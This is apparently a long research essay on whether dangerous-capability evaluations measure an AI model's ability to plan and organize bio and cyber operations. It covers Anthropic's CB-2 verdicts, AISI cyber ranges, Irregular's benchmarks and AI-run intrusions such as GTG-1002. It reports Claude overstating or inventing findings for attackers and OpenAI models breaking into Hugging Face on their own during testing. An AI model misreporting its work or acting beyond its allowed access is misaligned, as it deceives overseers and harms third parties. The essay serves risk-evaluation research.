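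In April 2026, Anthropic's definition of CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a literal reading of this definition, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said this wasn't the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

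Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). A well-resourced team with such a model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

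The new wording is clearer, but under it, a model that made a team of experts much better organized would not cross the threshold unless it also replaced the missing specialist. That is reasonable if a lack of specialists is what holds dangerous teams back, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes suggests that management has sometimes held them back too.

### Why Mythos 5.1 fell short

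Anthropic concluded in September 2026, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It gave four reasons. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it. It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found. It was badly calibrated about technical details, presenting guesses as firm estimates. Its strategic judgement was also poor.

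Anthropic uses "poor strategic judgement" to mean that the model builds on the user's framing instead of challenging it. The model also presents overly optimistic plans, reassures users that obstacles are not a problem until they push back, and misses how errors compound over a long programme. A planner who looks at each step separately can greatly overestimate a project's chance of success. If a project has ten steps that each work 90% of the time, and it gets one try at each, the whole project succeeds only about 35% of the time.

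One of the calibration problems is also a management problem, because a manager who loses track of how many staff they have will not assign tasks well. Mythos 5.1 produced plans that did not account for limits it had been told about, such as the available laboratory space and number of staff.

So Anthropic's inability argument depends partly on evidence about planning. But the same reviewers described the model as very strong at choosing scenarios, operational tradecraft and logistics. These findings may be compatible, because logistics largely means working out what a chosen course of action requires, while strategic judgement means choosing the course and knowing when to abandon it. A leader with good judgement might find a model very useful even if it could only do the logistics.

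Technical training without specialist experience wasn't enough to make up for the model's weaknesses. Some of Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a dangerous biological agent with the model, and graders found their plans only marginally feasible because of significant gaps in the protocols and operations. The fellows said the model pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, which seems to conflict with the complaint that it doesn't challenge its users.

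A defensive exercise gave a more worrying result. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

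Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. The specialists still had a modest advantage because they noticed technical problems, including a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged. The exercise is good evidence about whether a model can replace specialists, though the specialists in it weren't necessarily world leaders. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can organize people, because people directed the model.

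### A verdict from a few experts

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2. But they objected that the finding rests mostly on the model's failures in strategic judgement, ideation and calibrated guidance, and that only a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten, judged those failures. They also criticized Anthropic for not having outsiders check its biological and chemical findings before release, though it had done so for some other risks.

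Only three chemistry experts rated the model, so replacing one of them could change the overall impression. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0, meaning that it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

Anthropic still has a good reason to rely on people. Its automated tests are short and chosen to bring out particular skills, so they may miss how much a generally better model speeds up research, or how it performs in a real laboratory. The models also do very well on these tests. Mythos 5.1 matched top performers in the American labour market at designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Anthropic would have had more trouble arguing that the model was incapable if it had relied on that test alone. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, describes the same shift more critically,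 as a drift from formal tests to "vibe checks" because models keep getting top scores on the formal ones.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on the RNA task. They estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times more resources than the model, and recommended a larger computing budget. A larger budget might raise the model's score but would probably not change the verdict, because Anthropic treats success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2.

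Elicitation matters more for the planning failures because the verdict depends on them. Participants in the red-teaming exercises generally used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version. It reports that better prompting and software partly correct them, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort". It doesn't say that poor strategic judgement also persists despite such effort, so a determined user might get better plans out of the model than the reviewers did.

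Mythos 5.1 readily revised its plans when users challenged them, and users who knew how to do so caught more of its errors. A group with the right experts would therefore suffer less from the model's overoptimism than the generalists in a trial, provided the experts were willing to challenge its plans.

Still, the verdict doesn't depend on a single panel. In April, reviewers of Mythos Preview had complained about overconfidence and poor strategic judgement, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The weakness seems real, but it is less clear how long it will last or how much it would limit a skilled group.

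### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that it fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said that they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

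The graders estimated that the submissions written with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for those written with Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently helps people produce an ambitious plan much faster, but the plan may not work. Anthropic again found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant studies and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

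Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method will give advance warning of a sudden improvement. Without a threshold set beforehand, it is hard to tell when the argument that a model lacks a capability has failed. Anthropic did publish some thresholds in April. For example, it said Mythos Preview would plausibly have reached the CB-2 level if at least three experts, making up at least a third of the panel, had given it the top uplift rating.

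### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also test planning to some extent, mostly through questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) includes long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and lists accurate planning among the sensitive information they cover. In the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the criterion is whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help in reference scenarios to add severe expected harm. That criterion is broad enough to include help with organizing, but such help would count only if a developer put it into the scenarios.

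Outsiders cannot easily check how much planning these tests involve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that developers most often reported publicly described benchmarks, on which models had quickly reached very high scores. For most of the other tests, developers disclosed too little about the methods and results for anyone to judge the tests' quality. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed rubric for a biological attack could help an attacker, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to fully explain the lack of disclosure.

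### Grading a plan and running a group

Of Puranam and colleagues' four problems, a written plan can address task division and task allocation fairly well, while motivating and informing people come up mostly once the work has started. Even division and allocation look easier on paper, as each stage of a real project shows:

| What an organizer has to do | What a written plan can contain | What its grade leaves out |
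|---|---|---|
| Recruit people | A list of the skills needed | Whether anyone with those skills would join and keep quiet |
| Assign roles | A sensible job for each kind of specialist | Whether this particular specialist is any good |
| Correct mistakes | Checkpoints and fallback options | Whether the organizer notices a false report or a failed step |
| Hold the group together for months | A schedule | Whether members stay, cooperate and keep working |

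The experimenters also found the participants, told them what to produce and set a deadline. In 16 hours, participants had little time to lose interest or fall out with a colleague. RAND's exercise ran longer, but seven weeks is still much shorter than the five years the Soviet anthrax transfer took, and RAND's groups only had to agree on a document.

A protocol's grade can overstate the danger. Anthropic stresses that there is a significant gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts too. A group might also have an excellent plan but nobody able to execute it.

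But a grade can also understate the danger, because a critical failure in a written protocol counts against it permanently, while a group carrying out a real project might recover from one. The group may notice that a step has failed, and a good organizer would then find out why, bring in the right person and try again. How often this would work depends on whether failures are visible, how much each attempt costs and whether the group can keep going without attracting attention.

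The biological evaluations contain a little evidence about learning from earlier attempts. In a variant of the RNA task, Anthropic gave its models eight reports on previous attempts, along with their scores, and asked them to do better. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had improved on all but one. However, the model worked alone on a computer and had exact scores to learn from. An organizer would often have to learn from a colleague's account of a failed experiment, and the colleague might be mistaken or embarrassed.

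Outside biology, Anthropic does test how well a model can carry out a plan. Its influence campaign evaluation has the model plan and run a covert operation to sway opinion in a simulation. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

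## Do cyber evaluations test the direction of a campaign?

Some of the newest cyber evaluations test whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack. They can go further than the biological trials because a simulated computer network lets the model act on its plan, usually without harming anyone. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after AI agents acted against real people, and by October it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In these evaluations, the model works alone or with other software, so they test only part of directing a campaign.

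### From single exercises to simulated networks

Capture-the-flag exercises, which the 2024 cyber template relied on, mostly test one skill at a time. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A real intrusion can take dozens of steps on many machines, so an attacker also has to keep track of what has worked and decide what to try next.

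AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network, and a full takeover requires 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment, and requires 7 steps.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps. AISI estimated that this was about 6 hours of work for a human expert, who would need 14 hours for the whole attack, though it later raised its estimate of the total to 20 hours. On the industrial range, even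 the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the 7 steps.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the user. A developer who tests a model on a small budget could therefore miss something that an attacker with more money could get the model to do.

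The extra tokens may have improved persistence more than planning. These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so a model could keep trying until something worked. Repeated tries also made up for much of the bad organization in the earlier five-task example.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range. It didn't complete the industrial one, but AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in an ordinary IT section of the range. Similarly, a range score wouldn't reveal that a model with weak technical skills is good at planning, because a model that can't get past step 5 never has to manage step 25.

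By May, Mythos had reportedly completed the industrial range too, along with 6 of 10 runs on the corporate one, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it did much worse than the leading American models, which by then averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, though it still completed the whole attack once.

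| Model on the 32-step range | Token budget | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

### A network with no planted route

The designers of the earlier ranges had planted a route for the model to find, so part of the planning was already done. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the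 older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

AISI gave the models only an objective. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

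This is good evidence that a model can plan its own work over many hours, but the test was easier than a real attack. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, and the objective was narrow. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, as it should when testing for inability.

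Constantin adds that AISI's results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that these models are safe because they are bad at hacking. Whether organizing ability undermines that argument now matters mainly for weaker models, whose developers can still make it.

An earlier test found weaker results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark published in June, found that AI systems varied a lot from run to run and struggled with the long series of steps after a first break-in. The ranges differ, so we can't tell how much of the contrast with Zero Energy comes from better models.

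An active opponent would make planning harder, because the attacker has to revise the plan while someone undoes its work. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ranges with AI defenders. Without defenders, AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time, depending on the setting. Opus 4.6, as the defender, kept the attacker out of all 15 machines in a military scenario. In a business scenario, it cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. A model that does well on an undefended network may therefore do much worse against a competent defender, though attackers won't always face one.

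### Tasks, paths and campaigns

In late 2025, Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, published *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The paper found that models were good at the tactical work of choosing the next command or probe but had trouble keeping a strategy coherent over thousands of actions. They lost track of what they had learned about a network and often failed to change course at a dead end. They still relied on people to set goals, orchestrate the work and correct errors.

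To measure this weakness, Irregular built a private set of scenarios, which it describes in *CyScenarioBench*. Each scenario is based on real incidents, but the simulated organization is new, so the model can't succeed by remembering a published solution. The designers draw an attack tree, a diagram that shows the possible routes to the goal and what an attacker must do before each step becomes possible.

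They then test models at three levels. A task is one isolated action, such as writing a piece of code, and requires no further planning. A path is one branch of the tree, so the model has to carry out several steps in order and remember the results. A campaign is a full simulated attack with several possible routes, obstacles and incomplete information, in which the model has to choose a route and recover when it fails. At these higher levels, Irregular wants to measure "orchestration", meaning the ability to combine techniques, information and decisions to pursue an objective.

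The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggest that whole scenarios reveal something that single tasks miss. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of attempts at the company's isolated network-attack tasks and 85% of attempts at finding and exploiting software flaws, but it averaged only 27% on the scenarios in CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both kinds of task and 59% on the scenarios, and it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once.

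Better planning could explain the jump from 27% to 59%, but so could better technical reliability. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps. If a model's chance of completing each one rises from 88% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from about 28% to about 60%, even if its planning is no better. Irregular records mistakes such as choosing the wrong branch or planning into a dead end, which would help separate the two explanations, but its GPT-6 Astra results include only success rates.

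### A separate score for planning

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* comes closer to treating planning as a separate ability. SOLVE+ is a system for rating the difficulty of a simulated attack. It covers six capabilities: finding software flaws, exploiting them, gathering information, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and "Planning, Orchestration and Operational Diversity". The last means breaking an objective into ordered tasks, managing their scope and dependencies, and combining different tools and skills throughout the operation.

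The people who design a scenario score it before they test any model on it. They rate each step on the first five capabilities and combine those ratings into a difficulty for the step. Planning gets one rating for the whole scenario, because it can't easily be assigned to a single step. The formula for the total is

score = P/5 + ln(Σeˢ − (n − 1))

where P is the planning rating, s is the difficulty of each step, Σ means adding up over all the steps, and n is the number of steps. The logarithm makes the hardest steps count most. Dividing P by 5 means that planning can add at most two points on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 10.

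Irregular applied the system to a ten-step exercise modelled on APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the planning rating was 4.2, so planning contributed 0.84 points to a total of 5.4. Making the operation 2.3 times as long, with steps of the same difficulty, would add roughly as many points.

The cap of two points is questionable. If every step in an operation were trivial but coordinating the steps were as hard as possible, the formula would give it a score of 2, which on Irregular's scale means easy enough for a newcomer to security research. Many large undertakings consist of fairly simple jobs that are very hard to coordinate. Perhaps hacking is different and most of the difficulty is technical. Irregular calls the weight its best estimate from its own data, and published this early version to get comments.

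SOLVE+ also rates scenarios, not models. A planning rating of 8 would mean that an operation is hard for a person to plan, and Irregular hasn't published planning scores for models. A model that completed such an operation would have shown considerable planning ability, but a failure would be harder to interpret. The step-by-step ratings can help a tester see which technical demand stopped the model, but they can't show that a bad plan caused the failure, because the planning rating is the same for every step.

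### Who made the decisions in GTG-1002?

In a real operation, investigators can sometimes see which decisions attackers hand over to a model. The best-documented case is a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it that November.

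Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. People kept these decisions:

- which organizations to target;
- whether to move from studying a target to attacking it;
- whether to use stolen login details to get further into a network;
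- which data to take and keep.

AI News puts the number of these human decision points at four to six per campaign.

The 80–90% figure measures the share of work, not the share of control. Someone who runs a large company may do only a tiny fraction of its work. Similarly, in one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

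It is less clear who divided up the work. Anthropic says that Claude served as an orchestration system, splitting complex attacks into small tasks for other copies of Claude. But it also describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system that people built. That system's own logic tracked the attack's progress and controlled when it moved to the next phase. The model probably chose many of the detailed tasks, while people and their software set the overall sequence, but the report doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

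People also had to check the results, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. An organizer has to know whether the work is done, and Claude's reports did not reliably show that.

Claude did give the group one kind of organizational help. It kept detailed records of each intrusion, so one operator could take over from another or resume work after an interruption. The group also appears to have handed its access to additional teams. Keeping members informed is one of Puranam and colleagues' four problems, and Claude helped solve it while following human orders.

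### Fewer human approvals in 2026

Attackers have since given AI systems more independence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Riley's summary of the company's account, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (2026), one person with AI can now run a campaign on the scale of a state's. If so, the model mainly removes the need for a team of hackers, rather than helping a leader manage one, and the operator doesn't have to recruit anyone, pay them or worry that they will talk.

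The contractor Booz Allen also sees people stepping in only at critical points. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors used autonomous systems against several government organizations in an Asian country in August. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reported that attackers had used a tool with 44 AI agents against Japanese targets. The number of agents doesn't show that a model was managing them, because the tool's developers may have fixed the agents' roles in advance, in which case people had already done much of the organizing.

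Google reported in November that its analysts believe Russian-speaking hackers ran the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The hackers' system linked several AI agents into a process that ran from researching software flaws to breaking into computers. Nobody had to approve anything once it was running, whereas GTG-1002's operators had approved each escalation.

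That doesn't mean the AI set the strategy. People still assembled the system, and a configuration file contained instructions for its user in Russian. Data from the victims pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, which somebody may have chosen as targets. The hackers seem to have made their decisions before the attack rather than during it, choosing what the system would look for and what it would do with whatever it found. The attack also left plenty of traces for investigators. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from security researchers at Palo Alto Networks, describes similar campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces.

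In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing safety testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

### Nobody to manage

The published results show that the best models can plan their own actions through a long attack. The evidence that models can direct other software agents comes more from real intrusions than from tests. Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench doesn't yet comprehensively cover scenarios in which several models coordinate. Good results in directing software agents wouldn't necessarily carry over to people, because a software agent doesn't need a reason to stay and an operator can restart it if it goes wrong.

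None of these tests puts a model in charge of people. Zero Energy has no simulated staff, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees with different personalities and levels of caution, but only as targets for the model to deceive. Deceiving them takes some of the skills of a manager, such as noticing when someone becomes suspicious and adjusting the message, but persuasion is only part of organizing people.

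Guiding a novice is the nearest thing to directing a person. Irregular argues that a model which can complete its scenarios could also lead a user with few skills through an attack, and it wants the benchmark to help measure this. The model would then be making the plan and a person would be following it. However, the published scores are for models carrying out the operations themselves, and guiding one novice would not involve coordinating a group of people.

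This gap may not matter much for attacks that happen entirely on computers, since software agents can increasingly do the work that a team of hackers used to do. It matters more when an operation needs someone to be physically present. Irregular left physical actions out of SOLVE+ because AI systems can't currently perform them, while recognizing that they can be critical to an operation's success. But a model might still be able to direct a person to perform them.

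## How could a leader's contribution be measured?

Economists can measure what a leader adds to a group by watching the same leader direct several groups, and much of this method would work for an AI model too. One good result may only mean that the group had good members. But if a leader's groups keep doing better than their members' skills would predict, whoever the members are, the leader is probably responsible. The leader effect is this difference in performance after accounting for the members' skills.

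Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, used this method on 249 people, each of whom led six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents. The AI agents were only followers, so the results don't show that a model can lead anyone.

### A puzzle nobody can solve alone

The teams worked on hidden profile puzzles, which psychologists have used since the 1980s to study group decisions. Each member has some clues that everyone shares and some that nobody else has, and the members can find the answer only by combining them. Groups are often bad at this because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and the decisive fact may never come up.

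In one of the study's puzzles, a team had to identify a strange fish and the virus that was making it ill. A simplified version of the first question might have five possible fish and these clues:

| Who has the clue | Clue | Fish still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The fish has no yellow spots, so it isn't a Yellowfish | 4 |
| First follower | Its fins rule out the Redfish | 3 |
| Second follower | Its teeth rule out the Bluefish | 2 |
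| Third follower | Greenfish migrate to find food | 2 |

The right answer is a 50% chance of Blackfish and a 50% chance of Greenfish. The third follower's clue is a distractor, which is true but doesn't help. A leader who never consults the second follower will assign a one-third chance each to Blackfish, Greenfish and Bluefish.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming added a leader to the usual puzzle. Each leader had three followers, who could text the leader but not each other. The leader asked the questions, managed the time and gave the team's final answer as a set of percentages. Answers closer to the correct percentages scored higher, so a leader who ruled out two of the three wrong fish did better than one who ruled out none.

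### From team scores to a leader effect

Before the group work, the researchers tested the leaders' "hard skills". The leaders solved similar puzzles alone with all the clues in front of them, typed as much of a news article as they could in a minute, and took a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers then randomly assigned each leader to six human groups, so that no leader would systematically get better followers.

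1. Predict each group's score from the leader's hard skills: G = γX + ε. Here G is the group's score, X is the leader's hard skills, γ is how much those skills usually matter, and ε is the gap between the actual and predicted scores.
2. Average the gaps over the leader's six groups. This average, a, is an estimate of what the leader contributes beyond hard skills.
3. Separate leadership from luck by splitting each gap into two parts: ε = a + e. The leader's part, a, is the same in all six groups and varies between leaders with standard deviation σₐ. The remainder, e, varies from group to group.

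Suppose a leader's hard skills predict a score of 60, and the six groups score 70, 64, 75, 58, 69 and 72. The gaps are 10, 4, 15, −2, 9 and 12, and their average, 8 points, is the leader's estimated contribution.

The third step is necessary because luck alone makes leaders look different from each other. If leaders had no influence and the gaps had a standard deviation of 1, the six-group averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.41 (1/√6). A statistical model estimates how much of the spread remains after allowing for luck. The result, σₐ, is the typical size of the leader effect, or how much a team gains when a leader one standard deviation above average replaces an average one.

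According to the paper's overview, the prediction also uses the followers' skills, but the formula includes only the leader's. Because assignment is random, omitting the followers' skills shouldn't favour any particular leader, though it does leave more noise in the scores.

### How much leaders mattered

Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better (better than about five in six leaders) raised a team's score by around 0.65 standard deviations, or about 0.55 after the researchers accounted for hard skills. *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives separate figures of about 0.61 for human teams and 0.67 for AI teams. These fall to about 0.46 and 0.52 with controls for the leader's characteristics.

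Averaged across the human and AI tests, leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. When the clues left two options equally likely, a typical poor leader put a probability of 28% on one option and 18% on each of the other four, which is barely better than a blind guess of 20% each.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming also report that a leader's identity explains more than half of the variation in scores. This figure is a little high, because each leader's average comes from only six groups and so partly reflects luck. Squaring the leader effect for human teams gives a share of about 37%, which is still a lot for one of four team members.

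Good leaders asked more questions than bad ones, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" and "us" more often, but they didn't write more. Leaders also tended to do better if they scored well on fluid intelligence, on reading emotions in faces and on a test of allocating resources. Their gender, age, ethnicity and education made no clear difference.

### A smaller effect among managers

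The puzzle probably makes leaders look more important than they usually are. All information had to pass through the leader, and only the leader gave the answer, so a poor leader could waste everything the followers knew.

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, used a task that looks more like ordinary management. They ran 728 group sessions with 555 people, and each manager led up to four different teams, each made up of the manager and two other people. Everyone solved numerical, spatial or analytical problems for eight minutes, and the team's overall score was its lowest score on any of the three types. The manager decided who worked on what and could change the assignments at any time. The manager could see the overall score but not which type of problem it came from, so they had to ask.

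This study's formula accounts for the skills of the whole team:

G = γₘ × manager's skill + γ_w × workers' skill + ε

A manager one standard deviation better than average improved the team's performance by 0.22 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the puzzle study. In this study, the workers could talk to each other and each could score points without help, so a bad manager could do less harm.

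Good managers matched people to tasks, but their monitoring and motivating mattered more. Other managers made about twice as many monitoring errors, such as failing to notice which type of problem needed attention. This fits the findings from the Indian weaving mills, where most of the benefit came after the consultants had delivered their recommendations.

Some evidence suggests that these short tests measure something real. Among 73 participants whose careers could be followed on LinkedIn, scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.16 more promotions a year, when the average was 0.25 a year. People who were eager to be in charge did slightly worse than managers chosen by lottery, which is relevant to harmful groups if their leaders also tend to appoint themselves.

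### Simulated followers

Testing a model's leadership would be much easier if the followers were simulated too. In the puzzle study, the test with human followers cost $114 per participant and needed two researchers to supervise it, while the version with AI followers cost $23 and ran by itself. It also didn't require getting many people online at the same time.

Weidmann, Xu and Deming used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to play the followers. Leaders' scores with these followers correlated at 0.81 with their scores with people, or 0.69 after accounting for hard skills. Both figures are corrected for random noise in the tests. Without the correction, they are 0.67 and 0.52. The corrected figures are better for judging whether the two tests measure the same ability. But someone predicting how a particular leader will do with people has only the noisy score, and a correlation of 0.52 leaves about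 73% of the variation unexplained.

Emotion mattered less with simulated followers. Leaders who expressed more positive feelings did clearly better with human teams, but with AI teams the link was about half as strong and might have been chance. Skill at reading emotions was also slightly less useful with AI followers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some leaders said good human followers were better to work with because they filtered information and occasionally suggested a better approach to the puzzle.

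Simulated people are also too alike. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared AI agents with human participants in a repeated game where each player could cooperate or act selfishly. The humans varied widely in how willing they were to cooperate, and the agents often varied less. The agents also responded differently from the humans to other players' behaviour. An organizer's hardest problem may be one unusually difficult member, and a simulation of only average people will leave that problem out.

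I would also not assume that the correlation of 0.81 carries over to models as leaders, because it comes entirely from human ones.

A model that leads copies of itself may phrase questions in a way that gets good answers from similar models, but do badly with people who skim its messages. To check for this, researchers would have to test a range of models with both kinds of team and see whether the scores agree.

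### The reverse test

A reverse test would keep the followers human and vary the leader, with a model leading some teams and people leading others. The project should be harmless, with parts that depend on each other. For example, five volunteers could spend an afternoon building a website for an invented museum. One would write the text, another make a map, a third translate, a fourth assemble the pages and a fifth check everything. Halfway through, the experimenters could change a requirement or withdraw a volunteer, so the leader has to replan. Graders who don't know who led each team would score the websites against a checklist.

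The experimenters would first test the volunteers' skills, then assign them to teams at random. Every leader would get the same information about the volunteers and communicate with them by text.

A model reads and types far faster than any person, and a current one would probably solve the fish puzzle easily once it had the clues. The formula can't correct for these hard skills, because researchers estimated γ from people and nobody knows whether it holds so far outside the human range. It would be better to stop leaders from doing any of the work themselves. Volunteers in every team could also ask the same model technical questions, in a separate window with no access to the team's plans. Every team would then have access to the same technical help, whoever directed it.

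The choice of comparison matters as much as the project, because a tie can mean very different things.

| Comparison | Question | Meaning of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| The model leads, or the volunteers organize themselves | Does the model's direction help a group with nobody in charge? | The model adds little to such a group |
| The model leads, or a volunteer leads | Is the model better than an ordinary leader? | The model leads about as well as an ordinary person |
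| A volunteer leads with the model's advice, or without it | Does the model help an existing leader? | The model's advice adds little |

A tie with human leaders would be evidence that a model can lead, so a developer couldn't use it to argue the opposite. The third comparison most closely matches a group whose leader asks a model for plans and passes on its instructions. It also avoids the question of whether people will accept orders from a machine. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), 93% of participants disagreed that an AI assistant was a leader of their team, even though it substantially influenced what the team paid attention to.

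### How many teams would it take?

The number of teams depends mostly on how small a difference the experimenters want to detect. For two equally large arms, the standard approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where n is the number of teams in each arm and d is the true difference between the arms' average scores, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power").

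| Difference to detect | Teams per arm | Volunteers in two arms, at five per team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 630 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 3,920 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 15,700 |

The two human studies suggest planning for a gap of between 0.2 and 0.5, but that range is only a rough guide. The studies compared average leaders with good ones, and the gap between a model and a person could be larger, smaller or in the person's favour.

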